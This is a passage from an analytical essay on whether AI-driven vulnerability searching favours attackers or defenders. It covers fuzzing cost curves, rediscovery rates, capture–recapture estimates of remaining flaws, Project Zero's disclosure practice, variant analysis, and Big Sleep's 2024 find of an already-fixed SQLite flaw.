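At first, extra searching by both sides mostly helps the attacker, because two random searches that each cover a small part of the system rarely hit the same place. Later, the defender has searched almost everywhere, so there is little left for only the attacker to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe call the early effect "gap exploitation" and the later one "defensive saturation", and compare the defender to a country building a wall along its border. A wall along half the border gives much less than half the protection of a complete one, because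 the enemy can walk around it.

If the defender always searches ten times as much as the attacker, the number of vulnerabilities the attacker expects to hold still rises and then falls, but the peak is ten times lower. In the system with ten vulnerabilities, the attacker never expects to hold more than a quarter of one. Searching more than the attacker therefore helps the defender much more than Anderson's example suggests, because Paddy and Brian are both still near the beginning of the curve.

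The formula assumes that the two sides' finds are uncorrelated, that nobody adds new vulnerabilities during the search, and that finds increase in proportion to effort until no vulnerabilities are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that reasonable changes to these assumptions, such as diminishing returns to effort, don't alter the basic pattern. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, point out that real systems rarely stay unchanged, and that new features, suppliers' updates and some security fixes introduce new flaws. They also stress that the result helps only defenders who invest in security. Many organisations spend very little on it because they don't expect anyone to attack them, so they never get near saturation.

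Better AI tools have the same effect in this model as more investment. Improving defenders' tools may also improve attackers' tools, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns, so the two investments tend to rise together. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automation's short-run effect was ambiguous, because more searching would help attackers at first, but automated tools might also lead both sides to the same flaws, which would help defenders. They thought defenders would win decisively in the long run if their tools could find a large majority of the flaws in their systems faster than new ones appeared.

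The surge in published vulnerabilities in 2026 doesn't show how close anyone is to that point. Finding twice as many flaws as last year could mean that defenders have found nearly all the flaws that exist, or that far more exist than anybody realised. Distinguishing between the two requires knowing *N*.

### The rising price of each new find

Real bugs vary in how hard they are to find, but the argument so far has assumed they are all equally hard. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, collected data from more than four years of processor time, with two popular fuzzers running on almost 300 open-source programs. They then rescaled the data to work out what larger numbers of machines would have found, generously assuming that the machines shared everything instantly.

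Doubling the number of machines found the same bugs twice as fast, but each doubling added only about the same fixed number of new finds in a given time. Every further vulnerability therefore required several times the machines already running, or at least a sizeable fraction more. In some programs the gains were even smaller, judging by how much new code the fuzzers reached. With one network tool, 64 machines got no further into the code in 45 minutes than eight did.

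Böhme and Falk explain this by the variation in how hard bugs are to find. A few are very easy to hit, and a great many are extremely rare. In their simulation, about as many bugs need two to four times the present number of machines as need 1,000 to 2,000 times, so each doubling of machines finds another batch of about the same size. The law would fail if all bugs were equally likely to turn up, as in Anderson's example, but Böhme and Falk's measurements don't fit that assumption. The table above therefore understates the difficulty of finding the last few per cent. A million agents might find the easy half of the bugs in days and still be missing rare ones many years later.

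In Böhme and Falk's example, Google's fuzzers have stopped finding bugs after a month on 25,000 machines. Google then uses 100 times as many machines for another month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker running the same fuzzer would need 100 times as many machines again, or 250 million, to find five more. Böhme and Falk put the chance that an attacker with only twice Google's machines finds even one at about 15% or less. That seems too low. A hundredfold increase is between six and seven doublings, so if it yields five bugs, one doubling yields about 0.75 on average, which makes the chance of finding at least one roughly 50%.

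This law hurts a defender who hopes to find everything, but it hurts a small attacker much more. An attacker with a hundredth of Google's machines adds only 1% to Google's earlier work, and so should expect about 0.01 finds. An attacker with as many machines as Google should expect about 0.75. Anderson's Paddy found a bug every year with a ten-thousandth of Brian's resources because there were always plenty of equally easy ones left. If Brian has already found the easy ones, Paddy will probably find nothing. An advantage in computing power is therefore worth more to defenders than Anderson's calculation implies, even when it leaves them far from finding everything.

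All of this assumes that the search method stays the same, though. When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners about the result, several replied that improving the fuzzer helps more than adding machines. Cornelius Aschermann gave the example of a fuzzer that uses the grammar of the inputs a program expects, and so reaches more of the code with a fraction of the computing power. After a switch to a better method, the first new finds again take little computing power.

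Discovering an attack class helps attackers in a similar way. Fuzzing websites for years, until new crashes became extremely hard to find, would have made them no safer against someone who had read Forristal's article. Böhme and Falk observe that most of the vulnerabilities in a program nobody has fuzzed before can be found with relatively few resources. When an attack class is new, almost no program has been searched for it, so an attacker with few resources who knows about the class regains Paddy's advantage.

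### From bugs to classes

Defenders can find every weakness in a system only if their search could reach everything in it, given enough effort. This is at least conceivable for the bugs in one program. A program that nobody changes has a finite amount of code, so defenders should eventually run out of bugs to repair. But *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) considers whether vulnerabilities could be "dense" in the mathematical sense, like fractions on a number line, where there is always another between any two. If they were, finding more of them would not bring a searcher closer to the last one.

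A tester can also sample a program's bugs to estimate the chance of finding a new kind. Suppose a fuzzer has tried a million inputs, and 20 kinds of failure have each appeared exactly once. A statistical rule that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's puts the chance that the next input will produce a new kind at 20 in a million. If many kinds have appeared only once, there are probably many more that haven't appeared yet. The estimate falls as the search continues and the one-off failures repeat, and at some point the tester can reasonably stop.

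But the estimate covers only what the search can reach. Böhme and Falk mention in a footnote that a fuzzer may have no chance of generating some inputs, and no number of samples will show what those inputs would trigger. The search also depends on its evaluator, the automatic test that decides whether an attempted attack has worked. If a fuzzer looks only for crashes, the estimated chance of finding a new failure could fall almost to zero while SQL injection remained possible.

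There is no complete list of attack classes and no known way of sampling from one. MITRE's catalogue contains the types of weakness that people have already recognised. Asking an AI model for new attack ideas is a kind of sampling, and a much broader one than fuzzing. If a defender asked 10,000 times and the last 1,000 answers contained nothing new, that would be decent evidence that this model, with these instructions, is unlikely to produce more new ideas. It would still be very weak evidence that no more classes exist, because a better model or a different question might produce some.

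This difficulty also limits the asymmetry argument. Premise 3 requires defenders to find every class, but a class that no attacker can find does no harm. If attackers have the same model as defenders, defenders only need to find the classes that people using that model could find, which could be far fewer than all possible classes. Defenders' failure to find anything new would then be some evidence that attackers will fail too. The strength of that evidence depends on whether attackers use the model in similar ways, and an agency that can give the model hints from its own secret methods would be using it differently.

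New technology also creates new classes of attack. Prompt injection could not exist until people built applications on language models, so a complete search in 2015 would have missed it. Defenders can win in the long run, as Garfinkel and Dafoe describe, only if they find flaws faster than new ones appear. Researchers can at least try to measure both rates for individual flaws, but there is no agreed count of existing classes, let alone an agreed rate at which technology adds them.

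Garfinkel and Dafoe also describe a case in which saturation probably never happens. A ship defends itself against missiles by firing interceptors, which sometimes miss. If interceptors hit nine times out of ten and the ship fires one at each missile, then on average one missile gets through in an attack of ten, and ten get through in an attack of 100. More investment by both sides helps only the attacker, unless the ship can fire so many interceptors that they form a solid wall. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt it could, partly because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

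It is unclear whether the supply of new attack classes is limited or keeps growing as AI improves. If each generation of AI opens up new classes and defenders are first to find a fixed share of them, better AI on both sides means more successful attacks with new classes. If people can make only a few dozen underlying mistakes when they build software, defenders might eventually find them all. They may not have to, since some defences work against classes that no one has identified.

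### A race for ten classes

A simple race model shows how much depends on the number of classes. It is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose defenders find classes at random at rate *D* and attackers at rate *A*. The chance that defenders are first to a given class is *D*/(*D* + *A*), and the chance that they are first to all *n* classes is

(*D*/(*D* + *A*))^*n*.

| Defenders' rate compared with attackers' | First to one class | First to all 5 | First to all 10 | First to all 50 |
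|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 3% | 0.1% | Practically 0 |
| 10 to 1 | 91% | 62% | 39% | 0.9% |
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 95% | 91% | 61% |

Defenders would have to search almost 200 times as fast as attackers to have a 95% chance of finding all ten classes first. As a rule of thumb, the speed ratio they need for a 95% chance is about 20 times the number of classes.

With the tenfold advantage that Brockman hopes for, defenders find 91% of classes first on average, but there is a 61% chance that attackers find at least one of the ten first. If each class that attackers find first leads to a limited number of break-ins, the total harm depends on the average, and a tenfold advantage prevents most of the harm expected in an equal race. But if a single class could let someone shut down a power grid, the chance that defenders find all ten first is the better measure.

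The model assumes that the race for each class is independent of the others, which may be wrong if the same AI leads both sides to the same ideas. It also assumes constant rates, but a head start would break this assumption in the defenders' favour. If each side would need a year on average to find any given class, and defenders begin five months before attackers, the defenders' chance of being first to one class rises from 50% to 67%, but their chance of being first to all ten is still only about 2%. With a head start of a full year, their chance of being first to all ten would be 13%.

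The most important assumption is probably that every class is equally usable. Some new classes affect only rare products or give an attacker very little. If only two of the ten could do serious harm to a particular defender, that defender's chance of being safe is 25% in an equal race and 83% with a tenfold advantage. These odds are much better, though it may be hard to know in advance which two classes to worry about.

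Attackers may also need more than one unknown flaw. Murphy and Stone note that some well-known attacks combined several exploits, and Stuxnet, the American-Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, used four zero-days in Windows. An attack that needs all four of its flaws reverses the asymmetry, because the defender can stop it by finding any one of them. If defenders have a 50% chance of having found each flaw, the attacker's chance of still having all four is 6%. With Brian's 1%, it is 96%, so the need for several flaws helps only defenders who already find a good share of what attackers find. Some attacks also need only one flaw, as when the visitor logged in as Alice.

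## Whether the same AI finds the same flaws

Anderson's calculation and Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula both assume that attackers and defenders search independently. If both sides run the same model, their searches probably aren't independent, because a flaw that is easy for the model to find is easy for both sides to find.

Suppose a product has 1,000 vulnerabilities, and the attacker and the defender find 100 each. If their searches are independent, they should have about 10 finds in common, which leaves the attacker with about 90 flaws that the defender has missed. If using the same model leads them to 60 of the same flaws, the attacker has only 40 that the defender missed. This overlap greatly helps a defender who repairs everything promptly. It doesn't help a slow defender, who has more reason to hurry because the attacker knows 60% of the flaws waiting for repair instead of 10%.

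### How often people find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017, before AI did much of the searching, measured rediscovery, which is when a second party independently finds the same vulnerability. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) used the records of two web browsers, a phone operating system and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic, to count the serious flaws that at least two parties had reported.

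| Software | Period | Serious flaws | Flaws with two or more finders | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These rates are probably too low. Once a fix is public, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so Herr and colleagues could count only repeat reports made before the fix. Some projects also keep poor records. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's list credits only one of them.

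Bad records can also push the rate up. The study's first version, whose abstract appears in Schneier's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), gave a rate of 15% to 20%. The figure fell after Herr and colleagues realised that many of Chrome's "duplicates" were pairs of reports from Google's own automatic testing system or from the same person.

Ablon and Bogart (2017) had much rarer data for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report. A private group, which they call BUSBY, let them study 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, of the kind that governments buy. They found that 5.76% of the underlying flaws in the group's stock became public in a typical year, and 0.87% in a typical 90-day period. Over the 14 years, about 40% became public, which seems to include about 4% that the group disclosed itself. Herr and colleagues found much higher rates over a similar period, with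 9.5% of Chrome's flaws and 20.2% of Android's rediscovered within three months.

The two studies measured different things. Herr and colleagues compared flaws that different parties reported to the same developer, and many of those parties were looking for whatever was easiest to find in a popular program. Ablon and Bogart compared a secret stock of flaws, chosen for their usefulness in attacks, with those the public discovered. They suspect that the private group also searched differently, since reading code by hand often turns up different flaws than fuzzing does. Neither study could count attackers who found a flaw and said nothing. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes a related point about the RAND report, that how often secret flaws become public isn't quite what worries critics of government stockpiles.

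The gap may also be smaller than it looks. Ablon and Bogart estimate that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before someone discloses its flaw, using a model in which the risk of disclosure stays constant over time. In that model, about 13% of the flaws (1 − exp(−1/6.9)) should become public each year, which is more than twice their own figure of 5.76% and close to the other study's 12.7%. The 6.9-year estimate is based on 127 exploits with a known discovery date and a clear fate, while the 5.76% is a median across years for a larger stock that includes exploits of uncertain status. But over 90 days, the same model gives only 3.5%, still well below the rates for Chrome and Android.

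RAND's comparison is closer to a contest between attackers and defenders, because BUSBY's researchers were looking for flaws to use and most of the people who made flaws public were trying to get them fixed. But if the overlap was low because the two groups used different methods, giving both sides the same AI could raise it. Ablon and Bogart write that even deeply buried flaws could show high overlap if several researchers used the same techniques.

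### Duplicate reports in 2026

By the spring of 2026, open-source maintainers thought they were seeing different people find the same flaws with AI. They discussed it in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), a thread on the oss-security mailing list about embargoes, the periods in which developers keep a reported vulnerability secret while they prepare a fix. Jeremy Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone else could easily find whatever a language model had found, and to give up embargoes for such flaws. Jacob Bachmeyer agreed, arguing that a model will give similar results to anyone who asks a similar question. Clemens Lang of Red Hat added that independent groups using language models were reporting the same flaws during the embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux kernel maintainer, saw duplicates arrive within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

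Douglas Bagnall (2026), who works on Samba, a program for sharing files between different operating systems, thought that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs had more than one reporter. He was the only participant to give a figure. He still saw a case for coordinating the release of fixes, since AI also makes it easier to turn a published patch into an exploit.

A participant writing as ROI AI (2026) disagreed, having seen little evidence of duplicates. ROI AI had sent about a dozen reports to one major project, and nobody had yet called any of them invalid or duplicate. If a third of valid bugs have two reporters, then one report in four repeats an earlier one, and a dozen reports have about a 3% chance of containing no repeats. So either that project's experience differed from Samba's, or its maintainers hadn't finished checking. ROI AI also argued that duplicates are useful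 because they show maintainers what to fix first. Herr and colleagues similarly suggested in 2017 that developers give priority to the kinds of flaw that people rediscover most.

More people are searching than before, and that alone produces more duplicates, so the gap between 12.7% and a third doesn't prove that models lead people to the same flaws. Suppose each searcher independently finds 10% of a program's flaws. Of the flaws found, 5% have more than one finder when there are two searchers, and 41% do when there are ten. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on the blog of Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, describes about twice as many security reports as in 2025, which itself had more than twice as many as earlier years. Almost all of them now involve AI, and some are very detailed duplicates.

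Stenberg (2026), in the October slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, attributes the duplicates to more than one person running the same tools. That is plausible, and the speed of the kernel's duplicates fits it. But quick duplicates aren't new. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries that Herr and colleagues counted came within a month of the original report. Separating the effect of shared models from the effect of more searching would require giving the same code to several people using one model and several others using different models, then comparing how much the findings overlap within each group.

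Counts from AI companies are hard to use for measuring how often the same flaws are found more than once. Anthropic has been searching other people's software with its models since April 2026 under the name Project Glasswing. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported that Anthropic had marked only two of 26,153 findings as duplicates by September. Two months later, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) counted 1,654 duplicates among 37,966 findings, or 4.4%. The increase more likely came from a backlog of duplicates being marked than from a change in what the model was finding. Most of the findings still weren't public in November, so the number of known duplicates could rise much further.

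### A fuzzer and an AI on the same code

The best measurement so far comes from Project Zero, a Google team that searches for unknown vulnerabilities. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two systems that Google runs on V8, the part of Chrome that executes the JavaScript in web pages. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer designed for this kind of software. Big Sleep is an AI agent that reviews each day's code changes and writes a test case for every bug it finds.

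Between April and September 2026, Fuzzilli filed 316 reports and Big Sleep 441. Many of Big Sleep's early reports concerned configuration problems with little effect on security. Only 178 of Fuzzilli's reports and 95 of Big Sleep's were labelled as vulnerabilities, and these included many duplicates. Groß therefore kept only the vulnerabilities that had led to at least one fix, which left 37 for Fuzzilli and 45 for Big Sleep.

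The overlap between those two sets was 25%. Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate overlap. One likely reason is that if an engineer quickly fixes a flaw that one tool reports, the other tool can no longer find it. When Project Zero ran experiments to test which vulnerabilities reported since 2023 each tool could have found, the overlap was roughly 60%.

So two tools that work in completely different ways could find most of the same flaws. Two copies of the same model may well overlap even more if both get enough time, but one run of a model can miss what another run finds, and Groß's experiments don't measure that variation. The result also comes from a single program, which Google's engineers have tested for years. In a neglected program with thousands of easy flaws, two short searches might find very few of the same ones.

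### Estimating how many flaws remain

Overlap can also be used to estimate *N*, the total number of flaws. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks. If a fifth do, the first catch was probably about a fifth of all the fish in the lake.

For software, suppose one search finds *n*₁ flaws, another finds *n*₂, and *m* flaws appear in both. If the searches are independent, the share of the second search's flaws that the first also found, *m*/*n*₂, should be about the same as the share of all flaws that the first found, *n*₁/*N*. Rearranging gives

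*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*.

In the V8 figures, one tool found 37 flaws and the other found 45. If the overlap, meaning the share of all distinct flaws that both tools found, is 25%, the tools have about 16 flaws in common and 66 distinct flaws between them. The estimated total is then 37 × 45 / 16, or about 104, which leaves 38 to find. If the overlap were 60%, they would have 31 in common and 51 distinct flaws, and the estimated total would be about 54, which leaves three to find. The same 82 finds could therefore mean that the search is almost complete or that more than a third of the flaws are still to be found.

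If the investigators don't notice that two reports describe the same flaw, *m* is too small and the estimated total is too big. If the searchers are similar, the estimated total is too small. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and a model can detect only 100 of them. Two people run the model separately. Each finds 60 flaws, and 36 of these are the same. The formula gives 60 × 60 / 36, which is 100. The two people have found 84 different flaws, so they conclude that 16 remain, when the true number is 916.

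Differences in how hard flaws are to find bias the estimate in the same direction, because both searchers find the easy ones. In a 2017 comment on Schneier's post, a reader proposed a version of this calculation and warned against relying on it for a mix of dissimilar programs.

The wrong answer in this example is still useful to the defenders. An attacker who uses the same model in the same way can find only the same 100 flaws, and the defenders have already found 84 of them. They are therefore well protected against that attacker, but hardly at all against one whose model can detect the other 900.

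### When the idea is rare

These rates all describe ordinary flaws, and nobody seems to have measured how often two searchers find the same new class of attack. The overlap is probably smaller. Two people who ask a model to check the same code give it almost the same task, but a request for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of has many possible answers. Which one the model gives depends on the wording of the request, the material supplied with it, and chance.

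Chance matters less as the number of attempts grows. Kettle's newer models reinvented an unpublished technique 30% of the time when given a related idea as a hint. If an attacker finds the technique using that hint, a defender who has the same hint and tries ten times has a 97% chance of finding it too.

Now suppose that neither side has a hint, and that the model produces a particular idea once in 100,000 attempts. If each side makes 10,000 attempts, each has about a 10% chance of getting the idea. Even if the attacker gets it, the defender's chance of having it too is still only 10%. If there are a hundred equally rare ideas, the attacker can expect to get about ten of them, and the defender will probably have only one of those ten. Running the same model as the attacker helps very little here, and the defender is in Brian's position again. If the defender could make ten times as many attempts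 as the attacker, as Brockman hopes, its chance of getting each idea would rise from 10% to 63%.

A little evidence from ordinary flaws points the same way. Bugcrowd, a company that organises rewards for people who report flaws, told Herr and colleagues that its most severe flaws had a second finder 16.9% of the time, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two levels of severity. Severe flaws aren't always hard to find, but if they are harder on average, these figures suggest that harder flaws are rediscovered less often.

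More attempts may not make up for a missing clue, such as an agency's unpublished method. A public clue can also lead many people who share nothing else to the same flaw. In 2026, Microsoft's fix for a Windows flaw known as Dark Elevator turned out to be incomplete. A researcher who describes the case on Project Zero's blog reported the remaining flaw, and so did 14 other people. All of them had the same published flaw and fix to start from.

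New attack classes may follow this pattern. If a conference talk contains most of an idea, many people could use their models to complete it within weeks, and defenders who read the talk would have a good chance of being among them. High overlap would also change the race for ten classes. The losing side would find each class soon after the winner, so defenders who found it first would have less time for repairs.

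### Running several models

Defenders can't choose which model an attacker uses, but they can run several models themselves. The most popular open-weight models are a sensible place to start, because many attackers will use them with fairly obvious prompts. A defender who does the same can fix the flaws this finds before those attackers exploit them. This is the cheapest way to benefit from the overlap between the flaws attackers and defenders find, and it works even if the model is mediocre.

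Beyond that, more runs of the same model will probably find fewer and fewer new flaws, as Böhme and Falk found when they added machines to a fuzzer. A different method can add much more. If Fuzzilli and Big Sleep overlapped by 25%, Big Sleep added about 29 vulnerabilities to Fuzzilli's 37, and even at 60% it would have added 14. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* reports that combining AI agents with a fuzzer called Jazzer exploited 35 of the 46 benchmark vulnerabilities that Jazzer alone had missed. The agents could work out which inputs would meet conditions that Jazzer's random changes kept failing to meet.

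The evidence for combining different language models is weaker. The three models in Echo's test had almost no findings in common, but many of their unconfirmed findings may have been false alarms, which rarely match. Bagnall observed that Samba's invalid reports all seemed to be "invalid in their own ways", while a third of the valid bugs had several reporters. The overlap between Echo's models might therefore be much higher for real flaws.

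The value of a second model depends on how well it finds flaws that the first one misses. Suppose two models each find 60% of the flaws in a program. If their misses are unrelated, they find 84% together. If the second model finds only 30% of what the first one misses, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar data, they find 72%. In both cases the defender pays for twice as much searching. A cheap way to check is to run the second model on code containing confirmed flaws that the first one missed, and count how many it finds.

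An attacker who wants flaws that no defender has found likewise has reason to avoid the models defenders use most, or to retrain an open-weight model on unusual material. Defenders therefore have to cover many models, while an attacker needs only one good one. This is the asymmetry argument on a smaller scale, but the asymmetry is easier to overcome here because there are few strong models. A large company could run most of them, though not a model that a foreign state had built for its own use.

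Varying the starting material may help defenders find new classes of attack more than adding another model would. This is a guess based on the reasoning above, and nobody has tested it. A bank could run one model many times, giving it old fraud cases in some runs, the designs of the bank's payment systems in others, and research on unrelated technology in the rest. Some of these runs should probably not see what the others have found. The notes that OpenAI's agents keep save them from repeating work, but a hundred agents that start with the same notes may also end up with the same ideas.

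## What Project Zero and variant analysis show

Variant analysis is a long-established method that uses a recently fixed flaw to look for others like it. Project Zero, the Google team behind the V8 comparison, has promoted it for years. The team is also the main precedent for the symmetry argument, because its researchers use attackers' skills for defence.

### How Project Zero works

Before 2014, some Google employees looked part-time for flaws in other organisations' software, and found Heartbleed, among others. In July 2014, Google set up Project Zero to do this work full-time. Evans (2014), who was hiring the team, wrote that the aim was to "significantly reduce the number of people harmed by targeted attacks", such as those on human rights activists. The researchers could study any software that large numbers of people depend on. They would report each flaw only to the software's maker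 and publish the details later.

Project Zero's researchers are outsiders, much like attackers, when they study Windows or an iPhone. That makes their work a fairer test of the symmetry argument than a company's checks of its own code, though unlike attackers, they don't have to hide what they are doing.

Google Project Zero (2019) gives a product's maker 90 days to release a fix for a flaw, or seven days if attackers are already using it. A maker that misses the 90-day deadline can have an extension if it commits to a fix within a further 14 days. Otherwise, the team publishes the technical details when the deadline passes. If the maker meets the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing, so that users have time to install the fix. For more than a decade before this, the researchers had let makers choose the date, but many fixes took over six months and some never came.

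By July 2025, Google Project Zero had reported 2,131 vulnerabilities under its 90-day deadline, roughly 190 a year, and vendors had fixed 95.5% of them in time. Since a 14-day extension became available in 2015, about 85% of fixes have come within 90 days and another 12% within the extension. Over seven years, one vendor became 40% faster at responding to reports about the same product. But Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline, so these figures may overstate how much fixes in general have sped up.

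Critics worry that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. Project Zero answers that a typical report covers only one part of a working attack, and that anyone able to build the rest could usually find a flaw of their own. This was a good answer when building the rest took months of expert work, but AI is reducing the work required.

In July 2025, Project Zero also began to announce, within about a week of each report, which product has a new flaw and when the deadline expires. Willis (2025) explains that a fix often has to pass from one maker to another before it reaches users, so the second maker needs to know that one is coming. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page still listed new reports in November 2026. Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025) expressed "mixed feelings" about the change. The team thinks the name of a product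 tells attackers nothing useful, since all complex software has flaws. That may be less true now that an attacker can use a thousand AI agents to search a product for flaws as soon as the team names it.

### What attackers actually use

Project Zero started a list of zero-days that attackers were caught using, and Google has published a review of them most years since 2019. These reviews are the best available evidence on whether attackers need new classes of attack.

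| Year | Zero-days caught in real attacks | What Google reported about their novelty |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 25 | A quarter were variants of publicly known flaws |
| 2021 | 58, later revised to 69 | All but two of the 58 resembled earlier public flaws |
| 2022 | 41 | 17 of them (41%) were variants |
| 2025 | 90 | Known problems were everywhere, but there is no figure for variants |

*A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022) reports that two-thirds of that year's 58 zero-days were memory corruption, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, and that most of those were of very well-known types. The two exceptions were both part of FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones through the messaging app iMessage. One began with an integer overflow, a familiar mistake in which a number grows too large for the space set aside for it. Its exploit, which impressed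 Stone, used more than 70,000 image-decoding commands to build a small working computer inside the phone. The other used only logic errors to escape from a sandbox, a barrier that confines a program. Both look like new techniques rather than new classes, so probably none of the 58 was a new class of attack.

Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) counts some badly fixed or accidentally reintroduced flaws as variants. For example, attackers in 2022 used a flaw in Apple's browser engine that its developers had fixed in 2013 and reintroduced in 2016. Eight of the 17 variants used in 2022 came from flaws that attackers had used in 2020 or 2021. In those eight cases, defenders had caught one attack but had not prevented a very similar one.

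The latest review, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), counts 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Memory errors made up roughly 35% of the 2025 total. SQL injection was still common in web-facing company equipment, 27 years after Forristal's article. The closest to a new class was a flaw in the part of Android that runs apps, which attackers exploited through a notification. Charrier and colleagues write that this class of vulnerability and the route to it "may be new publicly". But Charrier and colleagues had already seen attackers use the same route with known flaws, and the underlying error was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released.

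These figures cover only the attacks that somebody caught. Stone asks whether reviewers see the same types of flaw every year because those are the types they know how to detect. There were no known zero-days against cloud services or processors, which attackers surely want to break into. If defenders caught only one in twenty zero-days from unknown classes, attackers could have used 14 in 2021 with about an even chance that nobody would catch any. The reviews are therefore strong evidence that old classes still work, but much weaker evidence that attackers have no new ones.

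### Whether attacks became more expensive

Project Zero's slogan is "make 0-day hard". After nearly eight years of the project, Stone concluded that the industry wasn't doing so, because attackers still succeeded with known methods against parts of software that researchers had already discussed publicly.

The number of zero-days caught each year can't settle the matter. Google explains that the number can rise when security improves, because attackers need more flaws if each one is fixed quickly, and fall when security gets worse, because they can keep using the same flaw for longer. Better detection also raises the number, and Stone mainly attributes the 2021 record to this.

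Browsers provide better evidence. Zero-days in browsers fell from 26 in 2021 to 15 in 2022, and Google partly credited new defences in Chrome, Safari and Firefox. But the total number of zero-days fell by almost the same proportion, so browsers' share hardly changed. By 2025 their share was below 10%, a much clearer sign that the defences were working. Charrier and colleagues think they are, but add that attackers have also become better at hiding. Some attacks on phones in 2025 needed three or more vulnerabilities, partly because phone makers had blocked simpler attacks.

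Attackers also lose out when researchers find the same flaws they do. In 2022, Google saw more cases where two attackers were using the same flaw, or where a researcher reported a flaw that later turned up in an attack. Google couldn't measure the rate, but each such fix destroys something an attacker had spent resources to develop.

It is hard to tell how much of this is due to Project Zero, because browser makers built the new defences and nobody can observe the same years without the team. Some attacks also still took little effort. Charrier and colleagues describe one on Samsung phones that reached all of a victim's photos through a single flaw, which they call "quite shallow". Project Zero reports that one of its researchers found three flaws in a video component of Google's Pixel 9 phone after a couple of hours of reading, and that one of them was enough to take over the core of the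 operating system. The team has probably made the products it watches most closely harder to attack, but there is little sign that zero-day attacks have become hard in general.

### Variant analysis step by step

A pair of flaws in Chrome's audio code shows what variant analysis is supposed to prevent. Attackers used the first in 2019. A defender doing variant analysis would have gone on from there as follows:

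1. Read the fixed flaw and its patch, to see what the developers changed.
2. State the root cause in general terms. Here, two parts of the program that run at the same time could both use one piece of memory, because the code didn't lock it properly.
3. Search for other places where the same thing could happen, starting with the rest of the audio code.
4. Write a test case that makes the program fail at one of those places.
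5. Report the flaw, and check that the new patch covers every place that needs it.

In 2021, attackers used a flaw with the same cause in another part of the audio code. The flaw was also in Apple's browser engine.

The second step often goes wrong. Google complains that many software makers block only the route used in the attack they received, even though other routes lead to the same mistake. Describing the cause in general terms would cover those other routes too.

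Attackers do variant analysis too, and both sides can start from the same patch. In December 2020, the researchers Tielei Wang and Xinru Chi used variant analysis on a flaw in Apple's systems that attackers had exploited that year, and found a close variant. They saw that Apple had fixed the variant in test versions of its newer software, and they presented it at a conference in April 2021. Stone reports that an attack on the older macOS 10 used the variant and the same exploitation technique.

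Language models are better suited to variant analysis than to an open-ended search. Google Project Zero explains that starting from a known flaw removes much of the ambiguity, because the model can begin with a definite theory that a similar mistake exists somewhere nearby. A model can also recognise the same mistake in code with different names and layout, whereas a fuzzer only tries inputs and cannot match one mistake to another. Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, called the approach "really clever" in The Record's *Google uses large language model to discover real-world vulnerability*. He said it makes good use of how the models are trained, and that human researchers also tend to cluster around the same kinds of flaw.

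### The SQLite flaw of 2024

Big Sleep's first real find was in SQLite, a database engine built into a great many programs. The agent ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at the time. The team gave it recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that the developers might not have fixed.

One of these changes concerned how SQLite handles the conditions in a query. The agent guessed that similar code might handle some conditions wrongly, and tried to adapt a test that came with the change. The test failed to run because it needed an extension that this copy of SQLite lacked. The agent looked for a built-in feature that would do instead, chose one that generates lists of numbers, and eventually wrote this query:

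`SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1`

SQLite numbers the columns of a table, but uses −1 to mean the row's own identifier. One function didn't account for this value. It subtracted 1 to get a position in a short list, so −1 became −2, and the function would write to memory before the start of the list. An attacker could probably have exploited this in the version that users would have received. The team reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it appeared in any official release.

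Existing fuzzing had missed the flaw for mundane reasons. One setup didn't include the feature that generates lists, and another tested an older version of the function. The team then ran a fuzzer called AFL for 150 hours of processor time without finding the flaw. AFL is poorly suited to SQL, though, because SQLite rejects most randomly altered queries as invalid. Google Project Zero thought a fuzzer designed for SQLite would probably have been at least as effective as the agent.

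This case clearly supports the symmetry argument for single flaws. The flaw never appeared in an official release, so attackers could not use it against SQLite's users. But the agent had help from a check that SQLite's developers had written into the copy it tested, which stopped the program whenever the position in the list was out of range. The check served as the evaluator, and it existed because the developers had already imagined that the position could be wrong.

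### A flaw that attackers found first

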